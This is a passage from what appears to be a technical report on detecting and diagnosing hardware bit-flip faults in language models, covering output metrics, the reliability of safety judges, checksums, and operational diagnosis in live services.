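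The size of the divergence doesn't show whether the answer changed. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the healthy probabilities are 51% and 49%, and the fault reverses them. The divergence is only 0.0008, but greedy decoding now picks the other token. In a second invented example, the fault changes the probabilities from 99% and 1% to 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.78, nearly a thousand times larger, but greedy decoding still picks the same token.

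The divergence also doesn't measure whether the new distribution is better or worse, and averaging it over prompts can hide a large change on one of them. To compare the models over a whole answer, the evaluator should give both the same preceding text at each step, such as the baseline answer up to that point. Otherwise, once their answers differ, part of the divergence will come from the different text rather than directly from the fault.

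### Repetition and format checks

A common repetition measure, seq-rep-n, is

1 − (number of distinct n-token sequences) / (number of all n-token sequences)

The 200-token loop described above contains 197 four-token sequences, but only ten are distinct, so its score is 0.95. Its perplexity is 1.13, so no upper limit on perplexity would have caught it. Jumbled words have little repetition and high perplexity, so each check can catch a failure that the other misses.

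Models without hardware faults also repeat themselves, so repetition alone doesn't prove a fault. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which 73.66% of texts generated with greedy decoding ended in repetition. Fault-injection studies usually use greedy decoding, so they need to check the baseline run for loops too. Newer models also loop occasionally, and *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case with Gemini-2.5-Pro in the programming tool Cursor. Code, tables and song lyrics can also contain legitimate repetition.

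An evaluator can allow for this by testing the repetition limit on fault-free answers to the same kind of task and setting it so that it flags no more than, say, 1% of them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* describes several recent studies that set their monitors' false-alarm rates this way.

Format checks test whether an answer contains a required element, such as a closing tag or a valid option letter. They are quick to run and objective, but their value depends on the task. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's follow-up study, one format check would have caught nearly half of the new MMLU-Pro errors but none on the programming, trivia and policy tasks, because every wrong answer there kept the required tag.

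### Garbled text and refusals

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes three common ways to measure harmful output. The simplest searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot provide". Another uses a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, and the third uses a language model, called a judge, that follows written instructions.

A search for refusal phrases can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. In an invented example, an evaluator sends a model 100 forbidden requests. Without a fault, it refuses 95 and complies with 5. With a fault, it refuses only 60. But 35 of the 40 other answers are garbled, and only 5 comply, the same number as before. The result depends on the method:

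| Method | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Count answers without a refusal phrase | 5 | 40 |
| Judge that treats nonsense as safe | 5 unsafe | 5 unsafe |
| Judge with a separate label for nonsense | 5 harmful, 0 garbled | 5 harmful, 35 garbled |

Under the first method, the fault seems to have made the model eight times as dangerous. The second method gives the right number of harmful answers, but the fault seems to have had no effect. Only the last method shows what changed, so coherence has to be tested before harm.

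Published judges differ in how they label incoherent answers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the judges were told to treat incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had separate labels for harmful text, gibberish, gibberish with harmful elements, and answers that neither refuse clearly nor give direct harmful instructions. These separate labels suit fault experiments better, although none of them covers answers that are harmless but false.

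Searching for refusal phrases can also miss harmful answers. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's policy test, every breach began with a refusal, so a phrase search would probably have classified them all as refusals. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that its phrase-based detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe, missing most of the unsafe ones, and also missed most soft refusals.

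### How reliable are the judges?

Model judges can agree closely with people. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, three models voted on each answer, and the results agreed with human labels about 94% of the time for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers in each language. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa between the person and the judge was 0.86 on whether an answer complied unsafely, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

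*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported a much worse result. The researchers sent harmful requests to four language models, both directly and with four techniques for getting around refusals. They then compared four safety judges' verdicts on the answers with human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

The answers in this test were unusually hard to classify, because people labelled only those that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives 78% for harmful answers and 22% for harmless ones, which doesn't match its counts.) The near-chance result therefore doesn't apply to judges in general, but it shows that they can fail badly on answers unlike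 those used to validate them.

A damaged model is likely to produce such answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names distorted, high-perplexity text as one reason judges fail. The paper adds that a defence that makes models respond to dangerous requests with nonsense may confuse judges further. None of these studies tested judges on the output of models with bit flips, so an evaluator can't assume that either the 94% or the near-chance result applies to damaged models.

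Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all but one of the judges misclassified an answer, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, and sometimes the judges agreed almost unanimously on a wrong label. Shared mistakes are a concern for Yan and colleagues' experiment because their AI judges debated an answer only if they disagreed about it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures how consistent judges are with themselves and with one another on six safety criteria. Because it doesn't use human labels, this test can expose an unreliable judge but can't show that a consistent one is right.

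Wording that has nothing to do with safety also affects judges' preferences. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested five such features. According to the summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This could affect how judges rate answers like those in the policy test, which begin by declining and then break the rule.

If people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, an evaluator can correct the harm rate. Let f be the share of answers the judge flags, p the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful (the judge's precision), and m the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. The true rate is

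f × p + (1 − f) × m

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the flagged rate by precision. It does not correct for missed cases, because the researchers did not label the unflagged answers.

The judge's precision has to be measured on the faulty model's own answers. Suppose the judge in the invented example flags all 40 answers that aren't refusals, but only 5 of them are harmful. Its precision is 12.5%, and the corrected harm rate is 5%. On the healthy model, the same judge flags only the 5 answers that comply, so its precision is 100%. Using that 100% to correct the faulty model's harm rate would leave it at 40%.

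Searching for alarming outputs makes the problem worse. One technique in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate at first but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. A researcher who tries thousands of bit flips and keeps those that a classifier flags also risks selecting the classifier's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, testing 10,000 harmless flips on one prompt each would produce about 100 that seem to cause harm. Yan and colleagues used classifiers of malicious behaviour to choose their bits, so they may have chosen some because of such errors.

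Harm labels also don't show whether the content is true. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers judged whether the model had complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, but factual accuracy needs its own label.

The most reliable tests of factual accuracy have answers that a program can check, such as an option letter, a number, or code that must pass a set of tests. Automatic scoring can reject acceptable wordings of even short trivia answers, as it did in Yamamoto and Matsuura's test. For longer texts, a person or a model has to check each claim against a source. A model judge without a source may share the mistake, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which judges gave more weight to style than to factual correctness.

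### Five questions in order

An evaluator can use these measures to sort each answer by asking five questions:

1. **Did the model run?** Crashes, time-outs, NaN scores and blank answers go in their own group. If the evaluator leaves them out, the surviving answers will make the hardware look more reliable than it is.
2. **Did the output change?** If every token matches the baseline run, the fault was masked for this prompt. The answer may still be wrong or harmful, but the fault didn't cause that. With random sampling, the evaluator has to compare many answers from each model instead.
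3. **Is the answer coherent?** Repetition, unusually high or low perplexity and a broken format are warning signs, and a person should read the borderline cases. The evaluator should check for a switch of language separately, since the text may be perfectly readable to someone else.
4. **Is it correct?** The evaluator scores both the new answer and the baseline answer against a reference. Only a change from right to wrong is a new error.
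5. **Does it break the policy?** The evaluator asks this about every coherent answer, whether or not it is correct, and again compares the result with the baseline.

The last two questions need independent labels because an answer can be both false and harmful, such as dangerous medical advice based on an invented fact. An evaluator limited to one label per answer would undercount one of the two failures.

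Some answers are only partly coherent, like the correct answer about Paris that never ended. The evaluator can mark where the text breaks down and apply the last two questions to the part before that point. Otherwise, the policy check would miss harmful instructions that are followed by gibberish.

These questions classify answers, not faults, so identifying collapse still requires answers to other prompts under the same flip.

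The denominator also matters. In the example with 100 forbidden requests, the model complies with 5% of all requests both before and after the fault. As a share of coherent answers, compliance rises from 5% to 7.7% (5 of 65), only because fewer answers are coherent.

### How labels shift when a cut-off moves

Liu and Chen set their limit for catastrophic failure at a perplexity of 100 because this is higher than the fault-free perplexity of any model they tested. They also published each model's highest score, so it is possible to work out how some of the labels would change with a different limit. The table gives the number of failures in 1,000 trials on each unprotected model:

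| Model | Highest perplexity | Above 100 | Above 200 | Above 250 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 153 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 226 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 934 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,500 | 34 | 1 to 34 | 1 to 34 | 1 to 34 |

All four models have failures at a perplexity limit of 100, but only one does at 1,000. The conclusion that Qwen2.5-7B was the most vulnerable is safer, since its worst score is much higher than the others. A lower limit would change the comparison between defences. Liu and Chen's method and an older one called FaR both had no failures on any of the four models. But FaR's highest perplexity on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 30.4, compared with 15.5 for Liu and Chen's method, so a limit of 30 would give FaR at least one failure.

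A fixed perplexity limit is also stricter for some models than for others. With Liu and Chen's defence, perplexity never rose above 6.36 for Llama-2-7B or 15.52 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so their fault-free scores are probably not much lower. To exceed 100, Llama's perplexity has to rise about 16-fold, but Qwen's only about sixfold. A limit set at a multiple of each model's fault-free score would be more similarly strict for both.

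Yamamoto and Matsuura count a trial as a collapse if every answer in the batch has changed and the mean ROUGE-L is below 0.1. They chose 0.1 because the scores of collapsed trials clustered near zero, well below those of other trials. In their first study, 176 of 2,400 trials (7.3%) met both conditions. Another 102 changed every answer but scored at least 0.1. Removing the ROUGE-L limit would therefore raise the share of collapses only to 11.6%, so a small change in the limit should affect few labels in this data set.

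The same limits could work less well elsewhere. A flip counts as collapse only if every answer changes, so one that garbles 31 of 32 answers doesn't count, though it would if the threshold were 90%. Lowering the threshold to 90% would make no difference for the paper's batches of 2, 4 or 8, where the share of changed answers can't fall between 90% and 100%.

The mean can also be misleading. Suppose a flip changes all 32 answers, with 28 garbled and scoring 0 and four lightly reworded and scoring 0.9. The mean is 0.11, which puts the flip in the class that Yamamoto and Matsuura describe as coherent but altered text. Raising the limit to 0.15 would reclassify it as a collapse.

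Answer length matters even more. The first study used answers of up to 128 tokens, but a one-word answer can only score 0 or 1 when compared with another single word. A flip that changed every one-word answer to a different readable word would therefore count as collapse.

The two published cut-offs can also classify the same flip differently. If a flip made a model answer English questions in fluent Chinese, ROUGE-L would be close to zero and the flip would count as collapse, but the model's perplexity on English Wikipedia might still be well below 100. Labelling each answer and then reporting the share of incoherent answers for each flip would avoid most of these problems.

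### What a study should publish

Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend that fault studies report harm separately for each task, as a share of the answers that changed. Existing studies mostly give accuracy, perplexity or the number of changed outputs, which aren't enough to reconstruct that share. The other outcomes need similar detail:

| Outcome | Results to publish | Details that let others check them |
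|---|---|---|
| No usable run | numbers of crashes, time-outs, NaN scores and blank answers | how the averages treat these runs |
| Fluent error | for each task, how many correct answers changed, how many became wrong, and how many wrong answers became right | scoring rules, format failures, results of reading a sample by hand |
| Collapse | for each flip, the share of prompts with incoherent answers | the limits used, results at a higher and a lower limit, false alarms in baseline runs |
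| Harmful content | policy breaches with and without the fault, as a share of all requests and of coherent answers | the policy, the judge's instructions, its precision and missed cases on faulty output |

For harmful content, a study should also report how many different prompts and flips led to breaches, since a few sensitive prompts can account for all of them, as they did in the medical-advice test. Answers that are both false and harmful belong in both counts, and the study should state the overlap so that readers don't count them twice.

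Along with averages, researchers should publish the score of every trial and, where possible, the paired baseline and faulty answers. Others could then change the cut-offs or replace the judge without repeating the experiment. Examples are also useful if researchers explain how they chose them and include the baseline answer to the same prompt.

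## How can a hardware cause be recognised in a running service?

The operator of a live service may see a complaint or an odd answer, but has no baseline run of the same request. The answer alone rarely shows whether the hardware was at fault. Checking the stored data and the arithmetic, and testing whether the problem occurs on only one device, give better evidence.

### What the answers reveal

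Collapse is the easiest failure to notice. A monitor can flag repeated tokens, blank answers or characters from an unexpected script, and a badly corrupted weight usually causes these in many conversations at once. Meta reports that anomaly detectors find large deviations fairly easily, while smaller ones need extensive debugging. But software bugs can produce the same kind of text, so operators can't identify a hardware fault from the collapse alone.

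Fluent errors look like the model's usual mistakes, so an operator can notice them only as a rise in the error rate. Suppose a fault lowers a device's accuracy on test questions from 80% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 3,200 scored answers from that device. In a fleet of 1,000 healthy devices, the same test would wrongly flag about 25 as worse than normal.

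Policy breaches also occur without faults. If a model breaks a rule on 1% of risky requests and a fault doubles that rate, the operator needs about 1,000 risky requests on the same device to detect the change. Meta warns that silent corruption during inference can bypass privacy and integrity policies, but gives no example and doesn't say whether this includes a model's refusals.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that future monitors could run a question several times, or reword it, and treat differing answers as a warning. They haven't tested this. Models on healthy hardware also give inconsistent answers to difficult questions, so such a monitor might mostly flag those. It could also miss a corrupted weight that produces the same wrong answer every time.

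The pattern of affected requests is more informative than any single answer. Errors across all of a device's requests suggest a corrupted weight, while errors only in requests that share cached text suggest a corrupted cache block. A defective arithmetic unit may fail only on certain data. Because large models often run on many chips at once, the pattern may identify only a group of chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of bugs that degraded its Claude models, reports that each model runs on tens of chips or more.

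### Checksums on stored data

A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger piece of data. An operator calculates it while the data are correct and again later, and a different result means the data have changed. With a cryptographic checksum, or hash, even one flipped bit practically always changes the result.

To check the weights, the operator has to hash the copy in GPU memory, because the file on disk may still be intact. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second needs at least 7 milliseconds to read them all. This is about the minimum time for one decode step, which also reads all the weights. Calculating the hash adds to this, but a check every few minutes should slow the service very little.

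A matching hash rules out a changed weight only if the reference hash was calculated from correct weights. If a defective chip corrupted the weights while converting them to another format, a reference hash calculated afterwards would match the corrupted weights. Hashing the weights also can't detect errors in the arithmetic that uses them.

Cached data need their own check, which the serving program vLLM doesn't perform. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe a countermeasure that calculates a checksum when a block of shared instructions enters the cache and verifies it before each use. In their first study, the checksum detected all 120 injected faults, with no false alarms and a negligible loss of speed.

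The check limits the damage to one batch, unless the bit flips after the check but before the block is used. At the trivia harm rate of 0.31%, a corrupted block would spoil about 0.1 answers on average in a batch of 32. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a patch. The maintainers declined the report because they considered an attack implausible in current deployments.

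### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Software can also check a matrix multiplication without repeating all of it. Let A contain the activations, with one row per token, let W contain the weights, and let Y = AW. If 1ᵀ is a row of ones, multiplying a matrix by it adds up the rows, and

(1ᵀA)W = 1ᵀ(AW) = 1ᵀY

The software calculates the left side separately and compares it with the sum of the rows of Y. Here is a small example, with semicolons between rows:

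A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by W gives (62, 72). The rows of Y also add up to (62, 72). If a single bit flip turns the 50 in Y into 18, the rows add up to (62, 40) instead, and the mismatch exposes the error.

This check misses a weight that was already corrupted, because both sides of the comparison use the corrupted value. If a bit flip turns the 8 in W into 0, Y becomes [19 6; 43 18], and its rows add up to (62, 24). Multiplying (4, 6) by the corrupted W also gives (62, 24), so the check passes.

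To detect the corrupted weight, the software needs sums that it stored while W was correct. The two rows of the original W add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93, which are the row totals of the correct Y. The rows of the corrupted Y add up to 25 and 61.

The overhead of the first check depends on the number of rows in A. For a 1,000-token prompt, the check adds about a thousandth to the computation needed for the multiplication. When the model generates one token for one request, A has a single row, so the check repeats the entire multiplication. Floating-point rounding also makes the two sums differ slightly, so the software has to allow a tolerance and misses errors smaller than that.

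Because full protection would add memory traffic and require programmers to change many GPU routines by hand, Huang and colleagues checked only the layers that keep a token's list of numbers the same length or shorten it. This recovered 80 to 90% of the lost accuracy. The protected layers accounted for 30.56% to 32.14% of the matrix workload, depending on the model.

The workload figure measures arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the coverage figure is a share of lost accuracy, not of faults. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether the test faults were in activations or weights. This matters because the checksum they describe uses the current weights on both sides of the comparison, so it would miss weights that were already corrupted.

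### Generating the first token twice

Huang and colleagues also tested a way to protect the first token of an answer. After prefill, the model keeps its key-value cache and processes the last prompt token again to regenerate the first answer token. If the new answer token differs from the original, the software discards the run and starts again.

When activation faults occurred during prefill or the first token, this method detected 82.20% of those that lowered accuracy. It increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache during prefill, so the model read the same wrong data both times.

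A corrupted weight or a defective arithmetic unit that repeats its error would go undetected in the same way. The method also does not check the rest of the answer. It works best with greedy decoding, because random sampling can produce two different tokens even when there is no fault.

### Fixed test prompts

*LM-Fix*, the detection method by Tahmasivand and colleagues, runs a fixed prompt through the model and compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored reference. It treats any difference as a fault, even if the model would still choose the same token. The test can run either after each user's request and before the answer goes out, or at longer intervals.

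The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 GPU and injected 500,000 single bit flips into each. A longer test prompt found more of the flips but took more time:

| Test prompt, in tokens | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05–47.6% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 | 65.8–96.7% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

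The ranges cover all ten models. The abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, which matches the average for 200-token prompts, but five of the ten models were below that rate. The running times apply to answers of up to 200 tokens with a test after every request. The test would add a larger share of running time for shorter answers and a much smaller share if it ran only every few minutes.

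Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues found that these flips had no meaningful effect on perplexity, and call them safe. Perplexity can't rule out a changed answer when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a flip that leaves the last layer's values identical after 200 tokens probably has little effect on similar text.

A bigger concern, raised in *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), is that a fixed test prompt may not activate some parts of a model, so it can miss damaged weights there. The prompt can't test the embedding of a word it doesn't contain, for example, and in a mixture-of-experts model it can't test an expert that receives none of its tokens. Using several varied prompts would reduce this problem.

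The comparison also requires identical rounding, so each type of GPU and software set-up may need its own reference. Tahmasivand and colleagues write that the method covers arithmetic errors, but a one-time error that affects a user's answer will be gone by the time the test runs.

### Finding and repairing the damage

When *LM-Fix* detects a fault, it clears the processor's cache and repeats the test, in case the fault was in the cache. If the test fails again, the software compares each layer's output with a stored reference, finds the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix, and solves linear equations to recover the original values. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer and needs 1.9% to 5% more memory than the model alone. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that repairing weights this way is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

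*BitFlipScope* locates damage with or without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, it runs the same inputs through both models and finds the first block where their activations differ more than they normally do in healthy runs. It then identifies the faulty attention or feedforward layer, hashes its weight matrices, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a 16-block model, Karamat and colleagues estimate that this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

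When no clean copy of the model is available, the method slightly strengthens or weakens each block's contribution and measures how much the model's error changes. The error is unusually sensitive to changes in the damaged block. Testing eight strengths on 32 blocks takes 256 passes, and testing two would take 64. Each pass runs a set of questions, so if 64 questions are enough, as the researchers found, the two-strength test still processes about 4,100 prompts.

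Karamat and colleagues tested 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with faults in four different blocks of each. The method found the damaged block every time. When they switched off that block, the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. The larger model recovered from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% originally. Restoring the weights from a clean copy brought back full accuracy.

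However, the researchers chose bits that did severe damage. An accuracy of 3.2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The results don't show that the method can find a fault that causes only occasional fluent errors. An operator with a saved copy of the model can also reload it, although Karamat and colleagues argue that this can be slow for large models and that the copy may itself be damaged.

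### A diagnostic sequence

An operator who suspects the hardware can combine these checks:

1. Save the prompt, the answer, the software version, the random seed and the identity of the device, and stop sending it users' requests. Don't restart it yet, because a restart reloads the weights and empties the cache, which can remove the evidence along with the fault.
2. Replay the prompt several times on the same device, with greedy decoding or the original random seed. Use the original batch if possible, because a different batch can also change the answer. Then repeat the test with an empty key-value cache. If the error disappears, a cached block may have been corrupted.
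3. Replay the prompt on another device of the same type with the same software and settings.
4. Compare hashes of the weights in both devices' memory.
5. Run fixed test prompts on both devices and compare the token scores as well as the text.
6. Inspect the logs for corrected and uncorrected memory errors, crashes and resets. A clean ECC log doesn't rule out defective arithmetic.

The results narrow down the cause:

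| Original device | Other device | Weight hashes | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Right | Differ | Corrupted weight, or different model versions |
| Always wrong | Right | Match | Corrupted cache block, defective arithmetic, or a difference in settings |
| Sometimes wrong | Right | Match | Intermittent defect, or a software bug that depends on the batch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Match | Ordinary model error, software bug, or a damaged file that both devices loaded |
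| Right | Right | Match | One-time fault, discarded cache block, or an effect of the original batch |

Reloading the weights is a useful last test. If the hashes differed before and match afterwards, the fault was in the stored weights. If the same memory location fails again, the memory itself is probably defective.

Logs are more useful when engineers combine them across machines. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes this approach to crashes in OpenAI's data infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026), the engineers had strong evidence against every explanation they tried because they had mistaken two bugs for one. Bad answers from a language model could also have several causes, so it helps to group them by device, software version and date before looking for a single explanation.

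### Faults that disappear on replay

If a particle disturbs one multiplication, every replay will give the right answer, the hashes will match and the test prompts will pass. The software may also discard a corrupted cache block before anyone investigates.

Defective chips can be nearly as hard to catch. Meta notes that silent errors depend on data, temperature and electrical conditions, so a replay doesn't always reproduce them. If a device fails in one of every 100 replays, an engineer needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in only 10^−6% of replays, so the same chance would require about 300 million replays.

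An engineer can check a saved answer for signs of a fault by running it, together with its prompt, through the same model on a healthy device and looking at the probability of each token. A token with a probability near zero suggests that something went wrong, although the cause could also be a software bug. The check won't reveal a fault that only changed the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, because every token in the answer will look plausible.

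Because replay is unreliable, Meta also tests its machines routinely. Its Fleetscanner tool runs hardware tests during maintenance and covers all machines every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers all machines within days. Hardware Sentinel looks for processor cores with unusual patterns of program errors, without running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperformed the testing methods by 41%, but it cannot detect faults that change text without causing a program error.

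### Software faults that look alike

In August and September 2025, three software bugs made Claude's answers worse in ways that could easily have looked like faulty hardware. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a change in load balancing raised this to 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

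About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. A few defective machines could produce the same pattern.

The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on its TPUs (Google's AI chips) on August 25. The software sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and the model's code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

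The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. Its engineers couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

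Anthropic admits that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The test results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The company has since added checks for unexpected characters and planned continuous quality tests on its live systems.

When errors begin and which devices they affect can help distinguish such bugs from hardware faults. A software bug often begins with a new release and can affect every device running that release, whereas a hardware defect normally stays with one device or group of chips. Comparing different types of hardware can be misleading, because the second and third bugs occurred on TPUs that weren't defective. A fair comparison needs devices of the same type with the same software and settings.

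A successful rollback to the old software doesn't prove that the new software was at fault. Rolling back usually involves restarting the servers, which reloads the weights and can remove a memory fault.

### Has anyone traced bad text to a hardware fault?

No public account appears to trace bad text from a major language-model service to a confirmed hardware fault. Meta reported that a single computation error caused missing rows in a data-processing job, but that job didn't involve a language model.

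OpenAI found a possible hardware cause when it investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI tested each type of hardware and removed some older machines that had slight performance issues. The report doesn't identify a defect, and a problem shared by a whole type of machine could come from its software or rounding rather than faulty hardware. Another complaint, that the model switched languages mid-sentence, came from a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

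In early 2026, a developer reported that a language model produced garbage on his iPhone 16 Pro Max, with some internal values wrong by a factor of ten. The same code worked on an iPhone 15 Pro, a MacBook Pro and later an iPhone 17 Pro Max, so he concluded that his phone was defective. This is plausible, but a software problem specific to that model of phone could produce the same errors. Testing the code on a second iPhone 16 Pro Max would help distinguish the two.

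The lack of public cases is weak evidence that hardware faults never affect the answers people receive. Anthropic began its investigation about three weeks after the first bug appeared, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. That bug affected 0.8% of requests at the start, while one defective device in a service with 1,000 equally busy devices would handle only 0.1%.
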